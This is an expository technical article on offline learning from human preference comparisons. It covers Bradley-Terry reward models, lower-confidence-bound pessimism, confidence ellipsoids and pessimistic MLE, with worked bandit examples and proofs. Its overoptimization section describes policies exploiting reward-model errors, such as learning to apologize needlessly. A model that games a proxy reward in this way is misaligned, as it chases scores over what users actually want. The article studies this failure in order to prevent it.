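# Pessimism in offline learning from human preferences: confidence sets, lower confidence bounds and their guarantees

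## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline reinforcement learning from human feedback (offline RLHF) learns a policy from a fixed set of human comparisons, without collecting more. Each comparison pairs two options, usually chatbot answers to the same prompt, and records which one a person preferred. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing a response to each prompt. Pessimism is one family of methods for learning it. When the comparisons leave an option's quality uncertain, a pessimistic algorithm assigns it the lowest quality consistent with the data.

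Offline learning uses only existing data, whereas an online learner tries something, observes the result and tries again. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for learning offline. When patients, students or users are part of the environment, nobody has an accurate simulator of them and early experiments on the real people can do harm, so existing data are the only safe thing to learn from.

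### From comparisons to a policy

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the standard pipeline for language models in three steps. First, a starting policy, typically a language model already fine-tuned on example answers, generates two responses to each prompt, and labellers mark the better one. Second, developers train a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number, to score the preferred responses higher. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that its responses score highly. The reward model scores new responses from the policy during this last step, but labellers make no new comparisons.

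Training the reward model requires an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred, and the Bradley-Terry model uses the sigmoid $\sigma$ as its link. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the probabilities depend only on gaps, adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves them unchanged, and no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of reward. The sigmoid also flattens as the gap grows, so widening a gap from 6 to 7 moves the probability only from 99.75% to 99.91%, a change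 that would take a great many labels to detect.

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function under which the observed comparisons are most probable. With $n$ comparisons, where labellers preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$ on prompt $x_i$, it is

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

with the maximum running over whatever class of reward functions one has chosen to fit. This is the same thing as minimizing the cross-entropy loss that practitioners use for reward models.

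*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats prompts and responses as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action. A prompt arrives from a fixed distribution, the policy picks a response, the response earns its reward, and the episode ends. This is the one-step case of a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another given the action, and a reward at each step. Markov decision processes with more steps model tasks in which each action affects the situation for the next, such as driving a robot or holding a long conversation. The value of a policy in a Markov decision process is the expected sum of rewards over the whole run.

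The obvious thing to do with $\hat r$ is to give each prompt the response that $\hat r$ ranks highest. That is the greedy policy. To judge a learned policy $\hat\pi$, whether greedy or not, theorists use its suboptimality,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[r^\star(x,\pi^\star(x))-r^\star(x,\hat\pi(x))\big],$$

where $r^\star$ is the true reward and $\pi^\star$ the policy that is best under it. (For random policies, average over the responses as well.) The estimate $\hat r$ does not appear in this formula. A policy can look superb under $\hat r$ and still have large suboptimality.

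In practice developers rarely run the greedy policy. They maximize a KL-regularized objective,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the starting one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that the reference seldom gives. The solution has a closed form: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference, and as $\beta$ shrinks the policy approaches the greedy choice among the responses the reference can produce at all.

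Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that closed form to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward shows that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. The probability of each recorded preference is then a function of the policy, and one can fit the policy directly by maximum likelihood. DPO still fits a reward, expressed as a ratio of policies, and that reward can be wrong in the same places as a separate reward model.

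### Overoptimization

Wolf and colleagues describe how the pipeline goes wrong. The labelled responses came from the starting policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike anything its comparisons covered. Some of those scores will be too high, and training favours the responses that receive them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had inadvertently learned to rate responses highly if they contained an apology. Training against that score pushes a policy towards apologizing, whether or not the prompt calls for it.

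The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much to check a policy at every stage of training, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. From 90% of these they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then they optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, where the policy generates $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve for best-of-n followed

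$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}} d),$$

which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$ (the coefficients come from the fit, and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty). They had settled on this form from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then checked it on runs up to $n=60{,}000$, where it held. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in it, $d(\alpha-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$.

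Gao and colleagues also report two side results that matter for offline learning. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though they found no clean law for the size of these effects. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy. It acted much like stopping early, though they warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

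DPO is also subject to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the logarithmic curve fitted the win rates of DPO-type policies, as judged by GPT-4, even though there was no proxy reward model.

The missing law for data size arrived in September 2026, or at least a good candidate for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, begin from a stylized model in which the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $s$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses. About the others the learner knows nothing, so the most it can hope for is the best response among those it has seen, and the best of $m$ Gaussian draws sits only about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A separate argument caps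 what a policy can gain by moving a KL distance $K$ from its starting point. Together they give

$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound says that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Spending more than that buys no guaranteed improvement and risks overoptimization.

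To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. The slow growth looks solid, but its exact form is less clear. For the smallest proxy on noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell apart, while $\sqrt M$ explained only 80%. With Bradley-Terry noise, which altered about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to around 95%. The labellers were simulated, and the paper leaves human preferences to future work.

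Aouad and colleagues located the peak from the gold scores. An offline learner has no gold scores, and the proxy keeps rising past the peak, so the learner cannot tell where the true reward starts to fall.

Fresh comparisons would help, and many developers collect them in rounds, but an offline learner has only its fixed dataset. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training, each time labelling the latest policy's own responses. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, most of all when they pooled the data from every round, but a little remained at the end under every design they tried.

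An imperfect reward model is not always harmful, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of the proxy $\hat R=R+c$, which is wrong by the same constant everywhere but ranks every response correctly, so optimizing it is harmless. Harm comes from errors that differ between responses, especially those that overestimate the reward of responses a search will find. Data that cover some responses well and others poorly produce errors of this kind.

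### Pessimism when rewards are observed

Researchers first worked out the remedy for an easier problem, in which the dataset records rewards directly rather than comparisons. For example, the dataset might cover two slot machines, arms A and B. Arm A always pays 0.5, and the dataset contains 10,000 pulls of it. Arm B pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true mean is 0.25, but the dataset contains only one pull of it, which happened to pay 1.

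The greedy rule compares the averages, 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and picks B. It loses 0.25 on every future pull, and adding another million pulls of A to the dataset would not change this.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyse the alternative of ranking arms by a lower confidence bound (LCB). For rewards between 0 and 1, they subtract from each arm's average a margin

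$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of arms, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that some arm's average is off by more than its margin. With two arms and $\delta=0.05$ the numbers come out like this:

| | Pulls | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.485 | 0.515 |
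| Arm B | 1 | 1.000 | 1.480 | −0.480 | 2.480 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so B's interval rules out no possible value, which is about right for a single pull. The LCB rule picks A.

With one arm like B, the greedy rule fails only if B happened to pay out, which is a quarter of the time. With nine more such arms, each pulled once, the chance that at least one of the ten paid out is 94%, so the greedy rule nearly always picks a bad arm. The margin on A increases only from 0.015 to 0.017. A language model choosing among an enormous number of possible responses has the same problem, but far worse.

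Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the effect spurious correlation. Although each arm's average is an unbiased estimate of its mean, the average of the arm selected for having the highest one is biased upward, because the selection depends on the same noise as the estimate. Averages over fewer pulls are noisier, so most of the wrongly selected arms are rarely pulled ones.

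The proof that lower bounds cure this is short. Write $\hat r(a)$ for an arm's average and $r(a)$ for its true mean, and suppose that every average lies within its margin of the truth, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $\hat a$ be the arm with the highest lower bound and $a^\star$ the best arm. Then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a^\star)-b(a^\star)\;\ge\; r(a^\star)-2b(a^\star).$$

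The outer inequalities hold because the averages lie within their margins, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ ranked first. The loss is therefore at most $2b(a^\star)$, which is 0.03 in the example. This bound doesn't include the chosen arm's margin, so it doesn't depend on how well the data cover the bad arms. For the greedy rule, the same argument gives a bound of $b(a^\star)+b(\hat a)$, which does include that margin. Since the choice of arm depends on chance, this bound is guaranteed to be small only if *every* arm has many pulls.

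Coverage is how well the data show what a policy does. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by single-policy concentrability, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the target policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the sampling probabilities match the counts in the example, the policy "always A" has a ratio of 1.0001 and "always B" has 10,001. Guarantees for greedy methods typically require a bound on the worst ratio over all policies. The guarantee for the LCB rule requires a bound only on $C$, the ratio for the policy it is compared with. With $N$ pulls in total, the rule's expected loss is at most of order $\sqrt{C\log(N|\mathcal A|)/N}$. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, at any sample size from 500 up, there are bandits on which the greedy rule loses nearly 0.3 in expectation even though the best arm supplies more than 90%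 of the data. The LCB guarantee also holds when the target is not the best arm, so the rule does nearly as well as any arm the data cover.

Jin and colleagues extended the principle to Markov decision processes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, subtracting at each step $h$ a margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the margins are valid with high probability, then so is

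$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. It is the bandit bound again, with the margins averaged over the states and actions that the *optimal* policy visits. This remaining uncertainty no algorithm can remove. If the data never show what a good policy would do, there is nothing to learn it from.

Pessimism can make the LCB rule miss a better arm. In the example, suppose B's true mean reward is 0.9. The LCB rule still picks A and loses 0.4 per pull. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the loss relative to B by twice B's margin, or 2.96, a bound too loose to be useful. The LCB rule also isn't always the best use of the data. When the best arm is known to make up more than half of the dataset, the error from copying the most frequent arm falls exponentially. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove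 that no setting of $\delta$ lets the LCB rule match the best rate both in this case and on more mixed data. With two or more contexts, however, LCB is optimal up to logarithmic factors however the data are mixed.

A learner who can collect more data should do the reverse and rank arms by their upper bounds. This is called optimism, and Jin and colleagues describe its bonus for uncertainty as the pessimist's penalty with the sign flipped. In the example, the optimist pulls B. After roughly thirty pulls, B's average has probably settled near 0.25 and its upper bound has fallen below A's, so the learner returns to A, having lost about eight units of reward in total. That is a small loss for finding out which arm is better, and the learner would have gained a lot of reward if B had been better. Offline, the optimist picks B and stays with it, because there are no further pulls to correct the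 choice.

The LCB rule needs an average reward and a number of pulls for each arm. Comparisons between responses contain no observed rewards, and almost every prompt-response pair has a count of zero. Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle in pessimistic MLE by assuming that the reward is a linear function of known features, so a comparison between two responses also carries information about others that share their features.

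## How accurately comparisons reveal a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues write their linear reward as a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

The feature map $\phi$ turns a prompt and a response into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the learner estimates the weights $\theta$. For a language model, $\phi$ is usually the pre-trained network without its last layer, so estimating $\theta$ means fitting a new last layer. Zhu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has norm at most $L$ and that the true weights $\theta^\star$ have norm at most $B$, so every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$.

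### What a comparison measures

Suppose a labeller compares responses $y_{i,1}$ and $y_{i,0}$ to prompt $x_i$. Write $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{i,1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i,0})$ for the difference in their features, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the labeller prefers $y_{i,1}$ and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-likelihood of $n$ comparisons is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[o_i\log\sigma(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)+(1-o_i)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\Big].$$

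This is logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences, a reduction that *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) also starts from. The features appear only through the differences $z_i$, so any feature with the same value for both responses cancels. Prompt length is one such feature, and its weight cannot be estimated from any dataset of these comparisons.

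Suppose there is one prompt and each response has its own indicator feature, so that $\theta$ is the list of rewards. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward, so Zhu and colleagues require the entries to sum to zero. This makes $\theta$ identifiable only if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. If labellers compared responses within group A and within group B but never across the two, one could add a constant to every reward in A and subtract a constant from every reward in B, keeping the sum at zero, without changing the likelihood.

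The feature covariance records which directions the data inform:

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_iz_i^\top.$$

It also supplies a natural way to measure error. For an error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^\star$, the squared covariance-weighted norm is

$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}^2=\Delta^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle\Delta,z_i\rangle^2,$$

which is the mean squared error in the estimated reward gaps, taken over the pairs in the dataset.

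### The error bound and its proof

The bound depends on how flat the sigmoid gets. Its slope at a gap $g$ is $1/(2+e^{g}+e^{-g})$, so if gaps can reach $G$, the inverse of the smallest slope is

$$\kappa=2+e^{G}+e^{-G}.$$

Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that, for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\lambda B^2},$$

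where $C$ is a universal constant. The $\lambda$ adds a little weight in every direction, which keeps the matrix invertible when the data leave some direction untouched. Setting $\lambda=\kappa^2(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2n)$ makes the two terms under the root equal, and the error is then of order $\kappa\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

The proof starts with the curvature of the loss. Let $\ell$ be the negative log-likelihood divided by $n$. Its matrix of second derivatives is

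$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

and since every slope $\sigma'$ is at least $1/\kappa$, this matrix is at least $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}/\kappa$. The loss therefore rises at least quadratically as one moves away from $\theta^\star$, apart from a linear term due to noise (strong convexity, in the covariance-weighted norm):

$$\ell(\theta^\star+\Delta)-\ell(\theta^\star)-\langle\nabla\ell(\theta^\star),\Delta\rangle\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\kappa}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}.$$

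Next comes the noise. The gradient at the truth is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(o_i-\sigma(\langle\theta^\star,z_i\rangle)\big)z_i.$$

Each bracket is a label minus its own probability, so it has mean zero and size at most 1, and the brackets are independent. Zhu and colleagues measure this gradient in the norm weighted by $(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which makes its squared length a quadratic form in the brackets. The matrix of that form has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, each at most $1/n$, so its trace is at most $d/n$. A Bernstein inequality for quadratic forms then bounds the squared length by a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, where the $d$ comes from the trace.

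To combine the two parts, note that $\hat\theta$ minimizes the loss, so $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^\star)$. Take $\lambda=0$ for simplicity, with $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ invertible. Then

$$\frac{1}{2\kappa}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}\;\le\;-\langle\nabla\ell(\theta^\star),\Delta\rangle\;\le\;\|\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}.$$

Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}$ gives the lemma. For positive $\lambda$, we add a term of order $\lambda B^2/\kappa$ to the right-hand side and solve a quadratic inequality.

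The argument treats the compared pairs as fixed and assumes that their labels are independent, but it assumes nothing about how the pairs were chosen. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses two labels for every pair, from two sources with different rewards. It applies the lemma to each source separately, so the two labels on a pair can depend on each other in any way, as long as different comparisons are independent.

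### The confidence ellipsoid

The lemma turns into a confidence set by collecting every $\theta$ within the stated distance $R$ of the estimate:

$$\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta\|\le B,\ \|\hat\theta-\theta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\le R\big\}.$$

The second condition describes an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$, and the half-axis along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$ has length $R/\sqrt{s+\lambda}$.

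Suppose we have 10,000 comparisons and three features. The responses differ by 1 in only the first feature in 9,900 pairs and by 1 in only the second in the other 100, and no pair differs in the third. The eigenvalues are then 0.99, 0.01 and 0. For small $\lambda$, the ellipsoid extends about $R$ in the first direction and about $10R$ in the second. In the third, its half-axis is at least $CB$, about as long as the assumption $\|\theta\|\le B$ already allowed, so the data rule out nothing in that direction. Since $R$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the second half-axis is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/100}$, where the 100 relevant comparisons correspond to the number of pulls of a slot machine.

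The ellipsoid also bounds the error on pairs that nobody compared. For any feature difference $u$,

$$|\langle\hat\theta-\theta^\star,u\rangle|\;\le\;R\,\|u\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

which is small whenever $u$ combines well-compared directions. A pessimistic policy subtracts a margin of this form from its estimated value.

### The size of kappa

| Largest reward gap | Chance of preferring the better response | $\kappa$ | $\kappa^2$ |
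|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

The error bound is proportional to $\kappa$, so the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $\kappa^2$. Raising the maximum reward gap from 2 to 10 multiplies that number by about 5 million.

The lemma's statement has $LB$ in the exponents of $\kappa$, but its proof has $2LB$. The proof is right because rewards run from $-LB$ to $LB$, so the gap between two of them can reach $2LB$. Zhu and colleagues also use $2LB$ in a later theorem that includes pairwise comparisons as a special case. With $LB=5$, $\kappa$ is 150 using the statement's formula and 22,000 using the proof's, which changes the required sample size by a factor of about 21,000.

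Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that in language-model applications one response often strictly dominates another, and that guarantees exponential in the reward range then become vacuous.

### Counting the noise as well as the slope

Much of this dependence comes from a loose step in the proof. If a labeller prefers one response with probability $p$, the slope of the sigmoid at that pair's reward gap is $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of the label. A lopsided comparison therefore adds little curvature to the loss and little noise to the gradient. The proof assumes the lowest possible curvature for every pair while allowing every label a deviation of up to 1, although no single comparison combines curvature that low with noise that large.

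Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, corrected the same waste for online learners. In a logistic bandit, the learner picks an option with known features and sees a success or a failure, such as a click, whose probability is a sigmoid of a linear score. Regret is the total shortfall in success probability over $T$ rounds. Earlier bounds on it were of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$. Faury and colleagues replaced the covariance by the Fisher information,

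$$H(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma'(\langle\theta,z_i\rangle)\,z_iz_i^\top$$

"Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits" (Faury et al., 2020) measures estimation error with the Hessian of the logistic loss (plus a regularization term), which weights each observation by the slope of the logistic function at that observation. The paper proves a concentration inequality that uses the actual variance of each outcome. Ignoring logarithms, its first algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ and its second has regret of order $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^2$. The confidence set is not an ellipsoid, because the weights change with $\theta$.

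The $\kappa$ in the second term still matters. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) notes that the bound looks independent of $\kappa$ only once $T$ exceeds roughly $\kappa^2$, which is about 485 million rounds for gaps of 10.

Only part of this gain carries over to offline preferences. In a logistic bandit, the reward is the success probability, so an error in the score loses almost no reward where the sigmoid is flat. In offline RLHF, suboptimality is measured in the reward before the sigmoid is applied. Mistaking a reward gap of 10 for a gap of 6 hardly changes the predicted preference, but it is still an error of 4 in reward.

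The better weighting does carry over. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, bound the score directly, for observations fixed in advance, and one of their examples is a shop that learns a user's taste by showing two items at a time. For any one feature difference $u$ of length at most 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

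$$|\langle\hat\theta-\theta^\star,u\rangle|\;\le\;3.5\,\|u\|_{H(\theta^\star)^{-1}}\sqrt{\log\frac{2(2+m)}{\delta}},$$

where $m$ is the number of distinct feature differences in the data. The bound needs enough data to start with: every $\|z_i\|^2_{H(\theta^\star)^{-1}}$ must be at most $1/(d+\log(6(2+m)/\delta))$. A version with 5.2 in place of 3.5 uses $H(\hat\theta)$, which one can compute from the data.

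An example with one feature and $\theta^\star=10$ shows how much the weighting matters. Of 20,000 pairs, half are close pairs, which differ by 0.1 in the feature and 1 in reward, and half are distant pairs, which differ by 1 in the feature and 10 in reward. The covariance gives a distant pair 100 times the weight of a close one. The Fisher information gives a close pair 43 times the weight of a distant one, because labellers sometimes disagree about close pairs and how often they disagree reveals the reward gap. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound of Jun and colleagues puts the estimate of the larger gap within 1.8 of the truth, while Lemma 3.1 allows an error of more than 400 even with $C=1$.

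However, the bound of Jun and colleagues holds for only one $u$ at a time. A learner who wants valid margins for all policies at once needs a uniform bound, and the one they derive from Faury and colleagues' work is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The single-$u$ bound also fails if developers chose later pairs based on earlier labels, as happens when they collect data in rounds.

Some dependence on $\kappa$ reflects a real lack of information in the comparisons. Since $H$ is at least $n\Sigma_{\mathcal D}/\kappa$, the new width grows at most with $\sqrt\kappa$, and the required sample size at most with $\kappa$ rather than $\kappa^2$. The sample size does grow in proportion to $\kappa$ if every pair that informs some direction is lopsided. Among 1,000 comparisons with a gap of 10, the expected number of upsets is 0.05, and the labels would almost certainly look the same if the gap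 were 15. Jun and colleagues prove that some problems require a number of samples proportional to $\kappa$, even when learners choose their own observations to find the best option. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* removes the exponential dependence for preference learning with an algorithm that chooses which responses to compare, which is not possible with a fixed dataset.

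Offline analyses have been slow to adopt the sharper weighting. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers more general rewards, bounds the squared error of reward gaps with a term that includes $\kappa^2/n$. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) has a factor that grows exponentially with the limit it places on parameter size.

### Rankings of several responses

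Labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked several responses to a prompt at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of $K$ responses as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all $K$, then the best of those remaining, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}e^{r(x,y_k)}}.$$

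With $K=2$ this is the Bradley-Terry model. One can maximize this likelihood directly or split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, as in InstructGPT's training. The estimate from split rankings still converges to the true weights, because under Plackett-Luce each pair on its own follows Bradley-Terry. But splitting treats the pairs as independent, even though a ranking that puts A above B and B above C already determines the order of A and C.

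The finite-sample bounds of Zhu and colleagues seem to favour splitting. The bound for the split estimator has the same form as Lemma 3.1, with the covariance averaged over all pairs within each ranking. The bound for the full likelihood multiplies $d+\log(1/\delta)$ by $K^4$, so with $K=9$ it requires 6,561 times as many rankings. Its version of $\kappa$ is also worse, growing like $e^{4LB}$ rather than $e^{2LB}$.

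Zhu and colleagues think that the dependence on $K$ is probably loose, and their proof supports this view because it bounds the noise from every ranking by its largest possible value. The proof also mistakenly bounds the squared length of a noise vector with $nK(K-1)/2$ entries by a multiple of $K^2(d+\log(1/\delta))$, even though that length grows with $n$. Using the trace, as in the pairwise proof, fixes the error and gives the same $K^4$ dependence.

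Large-sample theory, by contrast, predicts that the full estimator is more accurate than the split one. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the full estimator's error approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information divided by $n$, and the split estimator's asymptotic variance is larger. Zhu and colleagues checked this by simulation, drawing three-dimensional features and weights from a Gaussian distribution and generating between 10 and 500 rankings with $K=4$ and with $K=9$. Both estimators converged, but the full estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater at $K=9$. The simulated rankings followed Plackett-Luce exactly, so the experiment doesn't show which estimator does better on real people's rankings.

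Related work also suggests that longer rankings should help. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) studies learners that choose which sets of items to show, when the items have no shared features. If people name only the winner, larger sets do not reduce the worst-case number of queries, but if they rank the top $m$, learning is $m$ times faster. As for $\kappa$, *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (2021) extends the method of Faury and colleagues to outcomes with more than two values and gets regret proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$. Nobody seems to have done the same for offline rankings.

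### Constants and features in practice

Zhu and colleagues prove that a suitable $C$ exists but do not compute it. Anyone who builds the ellipsoid therefore has to choose a value for $C$, and the $1-\delta$ probability guarantee holds only if that value is large enough. The radius also requires a value for $B$, which enters $\kappa$ through an exponential, so a cautiously high guess can make the set far larger.

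Even with favourable constants, the bound is weak at realistic sizes. Suppose the last layer has 4,096 features, the dataset has 100,000 comparisons and gaps never exceed 2. With $C=1$ and $\lambda$ negligible, the lemma bounds the root-mean-square error of the estimated gaps by 1.9, nearly as much as the largest gap. Gao and colleagues' reward models began to beat chance at about 2,000 comparisons, so the bound is far larger than the error one should expect. The shape of the ellipsoid, which depends only on the compared pairs and $\lambda$, is probably more useful than its size.

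The confidence set's shape, however, depends on the features staying fixed. The InstructGPT developers trained the whole reward network, so $\phi$ changed along with $\theta$, and a covariance computed from the initial features no longer describes what the final model has learned from the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to build a valid bound even for features that change slowly.

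## Acting on the worst plausible linear reward

Zhu and colleagues propose an algorithm, pessimistic MLE, that evaluates each policy under the reward in the confidence ellipsoid that is worst for that policy, and returns the policy with the best worst-case performance.

### From the ellipsoid to a policy

With a linear reward, a policy's value depends only on the features of its responses, averaged over prompts. The algorithm subtracts a fixed reference vector $v$ from this average:

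$$u_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v.$$

The value of $\pi$ relative to $v$ is then $J(\pi)=\langle\theta^\star,u_\pi\rangle$. Subtracting $v$ shifts every policy's true value by the same amount, so suboptimality doesn't change. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Fit $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood, compute the feature covariance $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$, and form the ellipsoid of radius $R$ around $\hat\theta$.
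2. For each policy, find the lowest value that any $\theta$ in the set gives it, $\hat J(\pi)=\min_\theta\langle\theta,u_\pi\rangle$.
3. Return the policy with the highest $\hat J(\pi)$.

The minimum in step 2 has a closed form. Write $M=\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I$. Every $\theta$ in the ellipsoid is $\hat\theta-e$ for some $e$ with $\|e\|_M\le R$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality $\langle e,u_\pi\rangle$ is at most $R\|u_\pi\|_{M^{-1}}$. The choice $e=R\,M^{-1}u_\pi/\|u_\pi\|_{M^{-1}}$ attains this maximum, so

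$$\hat J(\pi)=\langle\hat\theta,u_\pi\rangle-R\,\|u_\pi\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

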